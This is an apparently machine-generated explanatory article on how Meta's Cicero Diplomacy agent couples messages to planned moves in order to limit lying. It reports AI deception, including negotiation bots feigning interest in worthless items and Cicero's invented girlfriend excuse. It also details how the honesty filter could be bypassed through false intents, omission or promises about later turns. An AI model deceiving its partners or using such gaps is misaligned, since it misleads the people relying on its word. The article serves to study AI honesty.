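# Generating negotiation messages from planned moves as a way to keep AI agents honest

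## Diplomacy, non-binding promises and four ways to mislead

In plan-to-message coupling, an AI agent that negotiates first decides what it will do. A language model then writes the agent's messages from that plan, or a separate check compares each message with the plan before the message is sent. The best-known agent of this kind is Cicero, which Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy against people. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) explains that Cicero's messages were based on the moves it meant to play because this makes the agent as honest as possible and helps it coordinate with others.

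How honest the agents are depends on what counts as misleading someone. Diplomacy makes that question unusually concrete because every player's moves become public at the end of each turn, and anyone with the message logs can compare them with what the player wrote a few minutes earlier.

### The rules that matter

Seven players each run one European power on the eve of the First World War. The map has 75 regions, 34 of which are supply centres, and a player who holds 18 centres wins outright. Most games end before anyone reaches 18. In the games Cicero played, the players then split the points in proportion to the square of the number of centres each held, so the average share is 1/7.

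In each turn, the players first talk privately in pairs about anything they like. Then they all submit their orders at the same time, one for each army or fleet. A unit can hold its place, move to a neighbouring region, support another unit, or (if it is a fleet) carry an army across water. All units are equally strong and there are no dice, so an attacker cannot push out a defender without support. A supporting unit stays where it is and adds its strength to another unit's move or defence, even if that unit belongs to another player. Players therefore need each other, and most of the talk is about who will support whom, but no agreement is binding.

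Suppose Russia holds Sweden with one fleet. Germany has a fleet in the neighboring Skagerrak, and England has one in Norway. England proposes that Germany attack Sweden and promises to support the attack. If England keeps the promise, Germany attacks with a strength of two against one and takes Sweden. If England sends its fleet north to the Barents Sea instead, Germany attacks alone, one against one, and fails. Germany learns whether England kept its promise only when everyone's orders are revealed, after Germany has already used its own move.

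### Why anyone listens

Economists call messages like England's cheap talk. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, define it as costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable messages that may affect what the listener believes. If a false promise carries no penalty, listeners may have no reason to believe a true one either. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, notes that every cheap-talk game has a "babbling" equilibrium, a stable pattern of play in which the messages carry no information and the listener is right to ignore them. In zero-sum games such as chess, where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, this is the only kind of equilibrium.

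But messages still affect the game indirectly, because the listener acts on them, and a misinformed listener makes mistakes. If the two sides want some of the same things, those mistakes hurt the speaker too. For example, if England really wants Russia out of Sweden, it gains nothing by letting the German attack fail. The seven players divide a fixed total, but any two can gain together at the expense of a third, and this shared interest gives their messages some value.

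Farrell and Rabin offer two tests for a statement about one's own intentions. The statement is self-committing if the speaker has a reason to carry it out once the listener believes it. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. Saying "I'm going to that restaurant" to a friend one hopes to eat with passes both tests. A promise to work hard on a joint project fails both when the speaker does better by slacking whatever the partner does, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

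The stag hunt falls in between and is the closest to Diplomacy. Two hunters get 9 each if both go after the stag and 7 each if both go after rabbits. If they split up, the stag hunter gets 0 and the rabbit hunter gets 8. "I will hunt stag" is self-committing, because if the other hunter goes for the stag, joining in earns 9 and hunting rabbits earns only 8. But it is not self-signalling, because a hunter who has already decided on rabbits still prefers the other to chase the stag, which earns the rabbit hunter 8 instead of 7. The game theorist Robert Aumann concluded that such a message should have no effect. Farrell and Rabin acknowledge that his argument has force but suspect that talk would still help a good deal in getting both hunters to go for the stag.

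England's promise can easily be of this kind. England may fully intend to give the support, but it may also want the German fleet busy in Sweden on a turn when England has plans elsewhere. Germany should therefore trust the promise only partly. *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) reached a similar result for firms deciding whether to enter a market with room for only one. It found that talk helps the firms coordinate, but that even a small conflict of interest keeps them from coordinating fully.

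People also lie less than the theory suggests, and this seems to hold even in Diplomacy, a game famous for betrayal. Peskov and colleagues (2020), in *It Takes Two to Lie*, collected twelve games in which players marked which of their own messages contained a lie. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, count 842 lies among the 17,289 messages, or about 5%.

### Lies and broken commitments

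Peskov and colleagues defined a lie for their players as saying something one knows to be false in order to deceive the listener, which is close to the everyday definition. Whether a statement is a lie therefore depends on what the speaker knew at the time, and with human players, only the speaker has direct knowledge of that.

A broken commitment is a different thing, and an outsider can check for it. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, define it with a simple test. Let $a^{i \to j}_{\text{msg}}$ be an action that player $i$ has told player $j$ it will take, and let $A^{i}_{\text{final}}$ be the set of orders that player $i$ submits at the end of the turn. Then

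$$BC = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a^{i \to j}_{\text{msg}} \notin A^{i}_{\text{final}} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The test is met when a player states an action that is not among their orders. Agreeing to someone else's proposal counts as stating it. The speaker's reasons do not affect the result.

Lying and breaking a commitment can each happen without the other. In one example from Wongkamjan and colleagues, Germany agrees with England to move to Sweden, then moves to Denmark to guard against France without telling England. Germany has broken a commitment, but it hasn't lied if it meant what it wrote. Wongkamjan and colleagues still class this as deception because England may have planned around the agreement. That stretches the ordinary meaning of the word, and "broken commitment" is the safer term because it leaves motive open. A player can also lie about what Turkey is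 doing without committing to anything. A player can even promise a move it doesn't intend to make, then change its mind and make it, in which case the lie can't be detected from the orders.

The test also works one move at a time. "Let's be allies" doesn't specify an order, so a player can betray an alliance without failing the test.

Cicero generates messages from an intent, which is a set of planned orders for the sender and recipient. Researchers can log this intent, whereas nobody else can see the plan behind a human player's message. With the log, researchers can check separately whether a message matched Cicero's plan at the time and whether the final orders matched the message.

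### Four ways to mislead

Misleading messages in Diplomacy fall into four groups, and a design that stops one of them can leave the others untouched.

The plainest way to mislead is *misstating one's present plan*. For example, England has decided to move its fleet from Norway to the Barents Sea but tells Germany that the fleet will support the attack on Sweden. Plan-to-message coupling is meant to prevent this. If the program that writes the message starts from the actual order, a promise of support contradicts its input, and a check that compares the message with the order can detect the contradiction. Both safeguards can fail in practice.

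*Promising sincerely and then acting otherwise without warning* can happen even when the same safeguards work perfectly. Germany's message about Sweden matched its plan when Germany sent it, but the plan later changed. Cicero's design allows this because the agent recomputed its intent every time it sent or received a message, then played the latest version. To prevent it, a designer would have to hold the agent to its earlier promises or make it send a correction whenever it drops one. But if the agent had to keep every promise, a rival could extract one early in the turn and exploit it.

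*Withholding or selecting what one says* can mislead without a false statement. Germany might plan to attack Norway but write to England only about Denmark, where its plans are harmless. Every statement would be true and consistent with Germany's orders, but England would still lose Norway. A check for contradictions would find nothing wrong, and only a duty to disclose would help. Wongkamjan and colleagues note that some top players deceive deliberately while never saying anything untrue. Silence is often the rational choice. Farrell and Rabin describe a worker who knows which of two tasks is worth doing and earns more by refusing to tell the employer until she becomes manager.

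The remaining way to mislead is *saying false things about matters other than one's own moves*, such as a rival's intentions, the reason for last turn's attack, or who one is. *AI Deception* (2023) gives an example from Cicero's own games. Cicero's infrastructure went down for ten minutes, so the bot could not play, and it explained this to a human player with a story about a girlfriend. The intent behind a message contains orders for armies and fleets, and no order could have contradicted that story. Stopping it would require checking messages against a record of facts outside the game.

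About a third of the human lies that Wongkamjan and colleagues tallied in 2025 (286 of 842) were deceptive moves. They classed 28 as feigned trust or loyalty, 27 as false excuses, 24 as withholding information and 459 as "other". (The five categories add up to 824, so 18 lies are missing from the breakdown.) The sorting is rough, since more than half the lies are in "other". The figure for withholding is surely too low, because players could only mark messages they had sent. Still, it would be hard to argue from these numbers that most lies in Diplomacy are about the speaker's next orders.

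The same researchers ran into this problem when they built a lie detector. Their program extracts the proposed moves from a message and uses Cicero's estimates of the game's value to judge whether the offer looks too good to be true. On 1,000 test messages containing 80 lies, it raised only one false alarm but missed 61 of the lies. Of those 61, 41 contained no proposed move to extract, and none of the 41 belonged to the deceptive-moves group. A detector is not a message generator, but any safeguard that checks only moves will also miss lies that don't propose one.

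### Deciding before speaking

The idea of separating the decision from the wording is older than Cicero, and one of the systems that prompted it had learned to mislead. For *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) collected 5,808 conversations in which two people divided a handful of books, hats and balls. Each person had a private value for every item, adding up to 10 points. The researchers trained a single neural network end to end on these conversations, so it learned the language and the bargaining together. When trained only to imitate people, the model was fluent but gave in easily. The researchers then rewarded it for its score in practice negotiations. They also had it simulate, before each turn, how the conversation might continue after each of ten candidate messages, and send the one with the best expected result.

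The improved negotiators bargained harder, and they also learned to feign interest in items worth nothing to them so that they could later "concede" them. Nobody had programmed them to do this. In one conversation with a human, only the two hats had any value for the model. It first asked for everything except the ball. When the human refused, it asked for just the hats and gave up the four books as if this were a compromise. It scored 10 out of 10 and the human scored 6. Lewis and colleagues point out that the people in the training data were generally honest, so imitation made deceptive messages unlikely, but choosing messages by expected reward reintroduced them.

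This model had no settled plan to compare its messages with. It chose each message for its effect on the score, and another component determined who got what after the conversation ended. In *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, He, Chen and colleagues (2018) separated choosing a move from wording it. In their system, a manager picks a bare negotiating step, such as "propose a price of 50 dollars", and a generator puts it into words. They considered end-to-end models hard to control and prone to broken or repetitive language, and were not trying to make the system honest. They tested it on the game from Lewis and colleagues and on haggling over second-hand goods. The separation let them train the manager for profit or for a fair split.

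Generating messages from planned moves would not have ruled out the trick with the books. A manager optimized only for its score can still choose to ask for worthless books as a deliberate step, and the generator will word the request faithfully. But the developer can now see that step and write a rule against it. The steps also leave out important details. "Inform" requires the generator to answer a question but doesn't specify the answer, so the generator can make up a seller's claims about the condition of a television.

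Cicero's dialogue model, trained on human games, generates messages from the orders Cicero currently plans to submit, which are a firmer basis than a negotiating step. A prompted negotiator, which is a general-purpose language model instructed to negotiate, has no such link between its messages and its orders. Nothing in its design stops it from promising support in a message and then ordering an attack.

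## Training a dialogue model to state the moves it is given

A language model can learn to turn planned orders into messages if it is trained on enough messages paired with the plans behind them. Human Diplomacy games provide plenty of messages but no record of the plans. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore had to reconstruct a plan for every message before they could train Cicero's dialogue model, even though some players were lying.

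### Imitation with a control

The messages came from webDiplomacy, a site where people play Diplomacy online. The dataset had 125,261 games, 40,408 of them with conversation, and 12,901,662 messages in all. The researchers held back 20,563 messages for validation and trained on the rest. They started from R2C2, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters that had already learned general English by reconstructing corrupted passages of internet text.

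In each training example, the model receives a description of the situation just before a player sent a message, and learns to predict the message. The description includes the sender's conversations with all six other players, the position of every unit, recent orders and the time since the last message. The input is limited to 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words). The team explained on Reddit in December 2022, posting as MetaAI_Official, that this usually leaves room for only a few turns of conversation. The input may therefore leave out a promise made early in the game.

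A model trained only in this way writes what a typical player might write in that situation. To steer it, the researchers added facts about each message to its input. A simple example is the sender's skill, rated from 1 to 5, which lets the model learn how strong and weak players write. During games, Cicero always sets this number to 5, so the model imitates the better players.

Intent works in the same way, except that it is a list of orders instead of a number. It covers both the sender and the recipient, for the current turn and on through the next turn in which units move. Let $x$ be the situation, $z$ the intent and $y$ the message, made up of tokens $y_1, y_2, \ldots$ The model, with parameters $\theta$, learns the distribution $p_\theta(y \mid x, z)$, which is the probability of each possible message given the situation and the intent. Training minimizes

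$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{k=1}^{|y|} \log p_\theta(y_k \mid x, y_{<k}, z),$$

where $y_{<k}$ stands for the tokens before the $k$-th. The loss is small when the model gives a high probability to each token that the human actually wrote. If $z$ helps to predict the message, training pushes the model to use it. During a game, the program can then supply a $z$ of its own and get a message to match. Meta AI's *CICERO* (2022), the company's announcement, gives an example in which Cicero plays France and the intent has England supporting a French move into Burgundy. The model might then write, "Are you willing to support me into Burgundy this turn?"

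All of this depends on having a good $z$ for every human message in the training data.

### Why the orders played make bad labels

The orders that the two players went on to submit are an imperfect label for a message. They are already in the game records, but they can differ from what the message says, either because the sender lied or because later messages changed the plan.

An example in the *Science* paper shows how plans change. England has a fleet in the North Sea and France has a unit in Belgium. England asks, "Do you want NTH to support BEL?", using the standard abbreviations for the two regions. France replies that the unit in Belgium is moving to Holland. England agrees to support that move, and both players order accordingly. If the researchers labelled England's question with these final orders, they would pair an offer to help defend Belgium with an attack on Holland. England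 did not mention Holland in the question because it did not yet know about the French plan.

A lie does more damage. Suppose England writes, "Alright, I'll support you in", but then sends the fleet into Belgium as the French unit tries to leave. Labelling the message with England's final orders would pair a promise of support with an attack on Belgium. From many such examples, the model would learn that players who are about to attack write friendly messages. Cicero could then give the dialogue model its true plan and still get a lie back, because the model was imitating people accurately.

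The researchers therefore needed labels that reflected what each message implied, whatever its sender later did. They defined a message's intent as the orders that the sender and recipient would most likely play if nobody wrote another message. The label does not describe what the sender was privately thinking, so if England's promise is a lie, the right label is still the support that England promised.

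They also considered richer intents, which could have included the moves of third players, the particular orders a message should focus on, or its tone. They decided against these because they are harder to label in human messages, harder for Cicero's planning component to choose, and more likely to give the dialogue model combinations unlike anything in its training data.

### Finding the turns where someone lied

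To produce the labels, the researchers trained a second model, the intent model, which reads a conversation and the board and predicts the players' orders. It too had to learn from orders that people actually played. If it were trained on every game, it would learn that players break some of their promises, and it would predict a betrayal wherever the position favored one. This would be a fault in labelling, because the researchers wanted it to predict the promised move even when a betrayal looked likely.

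The researchers therefore removed the turns most likely to contain lies. Players in the much smaller collection behind *It Takes Two to Lie* had marked their own lies as they wrote them, but the webDiplomacy records had no such marks, so the researchers looked for signs that someone would feel deceived on the following turn. They measured the probability that an early dialogue model, trained without intents, assigned to a player opening the next turn with an accusation such as "you lied to me last turn".

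The result is the lie score. For a turn with starting position $s_t$ and conversation $D_t$, it is

$$L(s_t, D_t) = \max_{i,j} \sum_{m \in M} P_{i \to j}(m \mid s_{t+1}, D_t).$$

Here $M$ is a set of accusing messages, $s_{t+1}$ is the state of the game at the start of the next turn, and $P_{i \to j}(m \mid s_{t+1}, D_t)$ is the probability that player $i$ sends message $m$ to player $j$. The sum is the total probability that one player sends another a message from $M$, and the maximum selects the pair of players for whom this is highest. The result can be high even if nobody made an accusation in the real game, because it depends only on how likely an accusation is under the model, given what the players said and then did.

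In the example above, France would have read England's promise of support and then seen the English fleet head for Belgium. France would be far more likely to accuse England in the next turn than if England had kept its word.

The researchers removed the 5% of turns with the highest scores and trained the intent model on the rest, the truthful subset. They chose this cut-off themselves, so it is not an estimate of how often people lie. *It Takes Two to Lie* reports a similar figure for human lies, but as a share of messages rather than turns.

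The name "lie score" is a little misleading, because the score also captures promises that were made in good faith and later broken. A player who changed plans would draw the same accusation as a deliberate liar. That suits the score's purpose, since training on either kind of broken promise would make the intent model give less weight to what players write. The score is less suited to finding lies that don't visibly conflict with the orders, such as a false report about what a third player is planning. Those lies can remain in the truthful subset, though they do less harm to a model that only predicts the orders of the two players in the conversation.

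### From a human message to a training pair

After training the intent model, the researchers ran it on every message in the training data. Each time, they edited the conversation so that the prediction would reflect that one message.

They first cut the conversation off immediately after the message, so that later changes of plan don't affect the label. To label England's question about Belgium, the intent model is given the question but not the French reply. The model's input also depends on whose orders it is predicting. It gets the sender's conversations with all the other players up to that moment when predicting the sender's orders, but only the conversation between sender and recipient when predicting the recipient's, as if the recipient were coordinating with nobody else.

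A question or a proposal leaves open whether the other player will agree, so the researchers added two invented lines after the message, one from each player, both reading "I've entered those orders". The intent model then predicts what the players would do if they had agreed to the suggestion. For England's question, it predicts that the North Sea fleet supports Belgium and that the French unit in Belgium holds its place.

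The invented lines probably work because people rarely write such things unless they have reached an agreement. Bakhtin and colleagues found that this made a similar model easy to fool. In one position, the model predicted a 94% chance that England would convoy an army to Norway. They then added a message in which Russia thanked England for agreeing to convoy the army to Belgium, although England had not agreed to this. The model now predicted an 85% chance of a convoy to Belgium. This weakness would be dangerous in a model that chose moves, but it is useful in one that labels messages.

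The predicted orders become the label in the dialogue model's training example. The input contains the board, the conversation before England's question, and the intent "North Sea supports Belgium; Belgium holds". The target is the question itself, "Do you want NTH to support BEL?" The dialogue model has to write this message when given the orders that the intent model inferred from it.

The same procedure turns England's later reply into another training pair. The conversation now includes France's plan to move to Holland, so the intent is for the North Sea fleet to support that move, and the target is "Alright, I'll support you in". The intent model should produce the same label even if England was lying, because its input doesn't include the orders that England eventually submitted.

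Lies therefore stayed in the dialogue model's training data. The researchers removed suspicious turns only when training the intent model, then labelled every message, honest or not. When the relabelling succeeds, a human lie keeps its wording but is paired with orders that match it, so it becomes an example of someone clearly stating a plan to give support.

### How accurate the labels were

To test the intent model, the researchers labelled 194 messages by hand with the orders each one mentioned. For "Can you move Munich to Burgundy?", the correct label was an order for the army in Munich to move to Burgundy. They counted how often the model's predictions contained the hand-labelled orders as they added improvements to it one at a time. The last column of the table below converts their rounded percentages into approximate numbers of messages.

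| Version of the intent model | Predictions containing the labelled orders | Messages missed, out of 194 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 77% | about 45 |
| Started from a model already trained on Diplomacy messages | 87% | about 25 |
| With the invented lines of agreement added | 93% | about 14 |
| Trained only on the truthful subset | 97% | about 6 |

The largest gain, ten points, came from starting with a model that could already write like Diplomacy players. The truthful subset added the last four points, but that is only about eight messages, which is weak evidence for the exact size of the effect. The subset might also have added more or less if the researchers had introduced it earlier. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of cutting off the conversation.

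The gain could also come from honest messages. A model trained on fewer broken promises should rely more on the conversation and less on which move seems best in the position. That would help as much with an honest proposal of an unusual move as with a lie.

Some of the remaining errors could reintroduce the original problem. If a position strongly favors an attack, the intent model may predict the attack despite a promise of support, and the dialogue model will then train on exactly the kind of pair that the labelling was supposed to eliminate. An error rate of 3% across nearly 13 million messages would produce almost 400,000 wrong labels. The number of harmful labels is probably much lower, since many messages mention no orders and many errors would have nothing to do with lying.

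The test also checks only the orders that a message mentions, whereas an intent contains orders for all of both players' units. Bakhtin and colleagues illustrate this with an invented example in which Turkey asks Austria to support its move to the Ionian Sea, to keep Italy out of the Aegean. The intent lists nine orders for the current turn, four for Turkey and five for Austria, and more for the next year. The message mentions only two of the nine, the Turkish fleet's move to the Ionian Sea and the support from Austria's fleet in Greece. The intent doesn't include Turkey's reason for wanting the move.

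From examples like this, the dialogue model learns to mention some of the planned orders, leave out the rest and add its own reasons. The labels were designed so that the orders a message mentions would agree with the intent, but they don't limit what the message leaves out or the reasons it gives.

### How strongly the intent steers the message

The intents helped the model predict human messages. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which is lower when a model gives the real text a higher probability. A perplexity of 8 means that, on average, the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely tokens. A model given only the conversation scored 8.02. Adding the state of the game lowered this to 7.94, and adding intents lowered it to 7.70. Some improvement was to be expected, because the intent model used the text of each message to label it, so the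 label contained information about that text. But the result shows that the dialogue model learned to use that information.

Changing the intent while keeping the position fixed makes the effect easier to see. In one test, Cicero played England near the start of a game. When the intent was for England to convoy an army to Belgium with French and German help, the model wrote to France, "Mind supporting Edi - Bel?", asking France to support the move from Edinburgh to Belgium. When the intent was for England to send the army to Norway and help France take Belgium instead, the model offered to support France's move into Belgium. Experts also rated messages as more consistent with the agent's plan when the model received intents.

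Bakhtin and colleagues give two motives for using orders as intents to control the dialogue model. It let the planning part of Cicero suggest moves that would benefit both players, and it meant the dialogue model did not have to learn which moves were legal and sensible. Cicero needed both to play well, and that was the main reason for building the control. A designer who did not care about honesty would have had the same reason to build it.

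### The same model can state a false plan

An agent with this design could still lie in two ways. First, it could give the dialogue model its real plan to attack, and the model could write a friendly promise because human attackers often do. The intent labels are meant to make this unlikely. Second, the agent could give the dialogue model a false plan and play a different one, which the training does not prevent.

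Suppose Cicero is playing England and has decided to send its North Sea fleet into Belgium. The program could still tell the dialogue model that the fleet will support the French move to Holland. The model would probably write something like "Alright, I'll support you in". It receives the board, the conversation and the intent, but no separate record of the orders England will submit, so it would write the same message if the support were real. Training the model to follow intents more closely would make the lie more convincing.

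A false friendly plan may even be easier for the model to express than a true hostile one. Bakhtin and colleagues note that when Cicero planned an attack, the intent was sometimes unlike those in the training data, because people seldom announce their attacks to the victim. Offers of support are common in human games, so the model has trained on far more messages like "I'll support you" than like "I'm about to attack you", and the relabelled lies add more of the friendly kind.

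Cicero's honesty thus depends on a rule outside the dialogue model. Noam Brown, one of the researchers, explained on Reddit that the model is trained to write messages that correspond honestly to its intents, and that Cicero "always inputs the action it actually intends to take". The model learned this correspondence from its training data. The rule that it receives Cicero's actual intent is set in the program that supplies the intent, so someone with access to the code could change it without retraining the dialogue model.

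The team may have considered changing it themselves. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*, a LessWrong post, quotes the researcher Adam Lerer as saying that they "abandoned" deception partly because Cicero was poor at judging how much a lie would hurt it in the long term. It is unclear whether they had built a deceptive version or only thought about one. Either way, this reason concerns how well Cicero would play, so the designers of an agent with better judgment about lying might decide differently.

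The dialogue model received no reward for honesty and no penalty for lying. It learned to predict what people write when given orders that match their words, and it would follow a false set of orders in the same way. This makes it hard to accept the most natural reading of Vice's *Meta’s Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie*, in which Andrew Goff, a Diplomacy champion who worked with the team, says that Cicero learned, as the best players do, that lying is a poor strategy. Goff also says that the language model had to overcome "the density of human lying in the training data", which fits the work on labels well.

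In Diplomacy, an intent can contain only plans for a board game, but Bakhtin and colleagues point out in their discussion of manipulation that similar control over a language model could be used to teach someone a new skill or to defraud them. The dialogue model's training would not distinguish between these uses. In Cicero, the planner chooses both the moves and what to tell the dialogue model.

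## Choosing the plan and checking each message during a game

According to Meta AI, Cicero goes from the board to a finished message in four steps. It first predicts what everyone will do, then refines those predictions and forms an intent. In the third step, the only one done by the dialogue model, it generates several candidate messages from the intent. It then filters those messages.

In the early position discussed above, Cicero plays England and can convoy its army in Edinburgh to Belgium or Norway. It has to choose between them before it writes to anyone.

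### Settling on one set of orders

The planner starts from the dialogue-conditional action model, which predicts the orders a human would play, given the board and the conversation. This model is easy to fool, as the invented thank-you from Russia showed, so the planner uses its predictions only as a starting point. It narrows each player's options to 35 sets of orders. Then, over 256 rounds, it shifts probability towards orders with a higher expected score (the predicted share of the game's points), while staying fairly close to the model's predictions. It does this for one opponent at a time, because only two players can read each private conversation. It then combines the six predictions and picks the orders that do best against them, with a small bonus for orders that fit the conversation so far.

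The bonus is 0.003 times the natural logarithm of the orders' probability under the dialogue-conditional action model. If the conversation makes one option ten times as likely as another, that option gains only about 0.007 in expected score. Cicero's earlier messages can therefore decide between two nearly equal moves, but they have little effect when one move is clearly better.

The planner keeps a range of possible orders for every other player, each with a probability, but it outputs a single set of orders for Cicero. Bakhtin and colleagues say this avoids inconsistency between dialogue and behaviour. If Cicero were playing England and the planner gave it a 60% chance of going to Belgium and a 40% chance of going to Norway, Cicero might pick Belgium when writing to France and Norway when submitting its orders.

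The same orders then go to the dialogue model. The researchers claim that this makes Cicero as honest as possible. That is fair for Cicero's own orders in the current turn, but those orders are only part of the intent.

### Plans, proposals and guesses

The intent also contains orders for the recipient and for later turns, and Cicero chooses these differently.

Cicero chooses which orders to propose to the recipient using the planner's predictions and the imitation intent model, which predicts what intent a human's next message would have in the same conversation. A set of orders qualifies if each source gives it at least a tenth of the probability it gives its most probable set. Cicero proposes the qualifying set with the highest expected score for itself. If none qualifies, it proposes the imitation intent model's most probable set.

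The bar is low enough to admit orders that the planner rates as unlikely. Suppose the planner gives a 40% probability to France ignoring Belgium, its most likely choice, and only 5% to France supporting the English convoy. Support is still above the bar of 4%. If it also passes under the imitation intent model and is best for England, it goes into the intent, and the dialogue model writes a message asking France for it. The proposal will often benefit France too, because the planner gives higher probability to orders that benefit the player who makes them.

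The imitation intent model predicts the orders for later turns. It takes the current turn's orders as fixed and predicts the most likely orders to follow, up to the next turn in which units move. Bakhtin and colleagues skipped the planner here to save time, reasoning that the future state of the board was too uncertain for careful choices to matter much. On the next turn, the planner starts again from the new board and the conversation, and it doesn't have to follow the predicted orders.

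When Cicero promises something for next year, it therefore hasn't decided whether to keep the promise. Noam Brown gave an assurance on Reddit that Cicero always gives the dialogue model the action it intends to take, but this can apply only to Cicero's own orders in the current turn. An offer of help next year may match the intent perfectly even though the planner has never considered providing that help.

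### Three plans for England

The two messages to France quoted earlier, about support into Belgium, come from a larger set. Bakhtin and colleagues gave the dialogue model three possible plans for England and generated a message to each of three neighbours. The full set shows what the model writes to different players when given the same plan.

| England's plan | Message to France | Message to Germany | Message to Russia |
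|---|---|---|---|
| Convoy the army to Belgium with French and German support, and take Norway without threatening Russia | Asks for support into Belgium | Asks for support into Belgium and predicts that France will fall | Asks how Germany will open, mentions a chance at Belgium and asks for help into Denmark next year |
| Convoy the army to Norway, and move to the Barents Sea against Russia | Asks what the plan is for Belgium | Announces both moves | Asks whether Russia minds an English army in Norway |
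| Convoy the army to Norway, and help France take Belgium before Germany can | Offers support into Belgium | Says Germany looks set for three new units unless France blocks it, and asks whether it will block Russia | Asks whether Russia minds an English army in Norway |

Bakhtin and colleagues call the messages consistent with the intended actions, and none of them denies a planned move, but a message can leave one out. Under the second plan, the message to Germany, which is not the target, mentions the move to the Barents Sea, on Russia's northern coast. The message to Russia mentions only Norway. It asks the same question, word for word, as under the third plan, which has no move to the Barents Sea, so Russia could not tell from it whether an English fleet was on its way.

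The third plan produces something similar for Germany. England plans to help France keep Germany out of Belgium, but its message to Germany names only France as an obstacle. Under the first plan, England asks France for a favour while telling Germany that France is about to collapse, a prediction that nothing in the intent could support or contradict.

These are a few illustrations from one position, so they can't show how common such messages were in Cicero's games.

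### Planning again after every message

Cicero recomputes its intent after every message and plays the latest intent. It therefore writes each message from an existing plan, and that message becomes part of the conversation it uses to make the next plan.

In another example from Bakhtin and colleagues, Cicero plays France and is stuck in a fight with England that both would gain from ending. It has just proposed a truce. The researchers tried three replies:

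- England agrees to leave the English Channel if the French fleet goes back to the North Atlantic. Cicero now predicts an 85% chance that England will withdraw. It pulls back its fleet as agreed and starts moving its armies away from the coast.
- England refuses, saying that it can't trust France. Cicero now expects an attack with a probability of about 90%. It keeps its armies on the coast and sends the fleet against Edinburgh.
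- England agrees, but only if France also moves its armies out of Kiel and Holland. Cicero pulls back the fleet but keeps the armies where they can defend the coast, because leaving would make it too vulnerable.

A single reply can therefore change a planned withdrawal into an attack, and Cicero has no step that reviews and corrects its earlier messages.

After Cicero replans, a separate model decides whether it should write to a given player at all, using the board and the conversation but not the intent. The researchers added two rules because this model led Cicero to send too few messages. In the first two years of the game, Cicero tries to write to everyone at the start of each turn. After that, it tries to write to a player whenever its first intent of the turn has one of them helping the other, or both attacking the same opponent. A planned attack on the recipient doesn't trigger a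 message under the second rule.

Cicero followed this cycle less strictly in its league games against people. Turns lasted five minutes, and producing a message took 10 to 30 seconds. If every incoming message had restarted the work, Cicero might never have finished writing a message. The researchers therefore gave each recipient's conversation its own machine and used another machine to update the orders. A message from Germany interrupted only the machine writing to Germany, so the machine writing to France could finish a message based on a plan that didn't account for Germany's latest message. Cicero also reused one intent for several messages if nothing new had arrived.

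Bakhtin and colleagues describe the resulting messages as slightly stale relative to the other conversations. The machines for different recipients also worked independently, and the planner relies on random samples, so two machines could plausibly have produced different orders for the same army. Each message would then match the plan on its own machine, but not necessarily the orders that Cicero was about to submit. The researchers don't report how often this happened.

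### Blocking messages that contradict the plan

The dialogue model sometimes writes nonsense or messages that don't match its intent, so every candidate must pass several filters. The broadest filter is a set of 16 classifiers trained to tell real human messages from damaged ones, such as messages with a wrong place name or with words filled in by a weaker model. Cicero discards a message if any classifier gives a high enough probability that it is nonsense. In the league games, the classifiers removed 53% of the generated messages.

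The correspondence filter checks for conflicts with the plan. Let $a^*$ be Cicero's planned orders for the current turn, $s$ the state of the board and $D$ the conversation so far. For a candidate message $m$, the filter computes

$$\Delta(m) = P(a^* \mid s, D + m) - P(a^* \mid s, D),$$

where $P$ is the probability that a dialogue-conditional action model gives to the planned orders, and $D + m$ is the conversation with the candidate added. It blocks the message if $\Delta(m)$ is below $-0.005$, that is, if the message would make the planned orders less likely by more than half a percentage point.

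Suppose England plans to enter the Barents Sea and the model gives England's full set of orders a probability of 10%. A candidate message telling Russia that England will stay out might lower this to 4%, and the filter would block it. The question about Norway would probably pass, because it points to a move England plans to make. A message about something unrelated would also pass if it left the probability roughly unchanged.

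The filter checks whether a message lowers the probability that a model trained on human games assigns to Cicero's plan, rather than looking for contradictions as a human reader would. It checks only Cicero's own orders for the current turn, so a false promise about next year can get through.

The filter has another gap if it subtracts plain probabilities, as the description suggests. When the planned orders start with a probability below 0.005, no message can lower it by more than 0.005, so the filter can't block anything. The probability can be this low because surprise attacks are hard to predict. It also covers the orders for all of Cicero's units together, and any exact combination becomes less likely as the number of units grows. The filter might therefore be weakest in some of the situations where a false reassurance would do the most damage.

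One of the researchers wrote on Reddit, under the team's account MetaAI_Official, that the check removes "the most egregious cases" of messages that don't correspond to the intended action. The filter's measured accuracy is consistent with this modest claim. Popular Science's *Meta’s new AI can use deceit to conquer a board game world* gives the filters more credit, reporting that early versions of the bot were more openly deceptive and played poorly, and that adding filters to make it lie less led to much better results.

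The published simulations don't confirm that account. Bakhtin and colleagues played one Cicero against six agents that imitated human players. Its average score rose from 32.0% to 35.5% when they removed both the intents and all the filters. They attribute the increase to the agent sending more messages without filters, because the imitation agents respond to frequent friendly messages almost regardless of content. When the opponents were six copies of Cicero, removing the intents and filters made no clear difference. People would presumably be harder to win over with empty talk, but the team never tested a version without intents with human players because they expected it to frustrate the players.

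### Blocking messages that would cost points

Giving the dialogue model the true plan can hurt Cicero's play, because its messages may reveal the plan to opponents. If England tells Russia that a fleet is coming, Russia can defend itself. Bakhtin and colleagues compare this to announcing a plan to play rock in rock-paper-scissors. The value filter is meant to stop such leaks.

Cicero first samples eight candidate messages. For each one, it adds the message to the conversation and runs the planner again to predict how the recipient would respond. It then calculates

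$$V(m) = \mathbb{E}_{a_j \sim \pi_j(\cdot \mid s, D + m)}\left[u(a^*, a_j)\right],$$

where $\pi_j$ is the predicted behaviour of the recipient $j$ after reading the message, $a_j$ stands for the recipient's orders, and $u$ is Cicero's expected score. Cicero's own orders $a^*$ stay the same throughout. The filter therefore compares messages by how well they prepare the recipient for a plan that Cicero has already chosen. The recipient can react to the message but doesn't know the plan.

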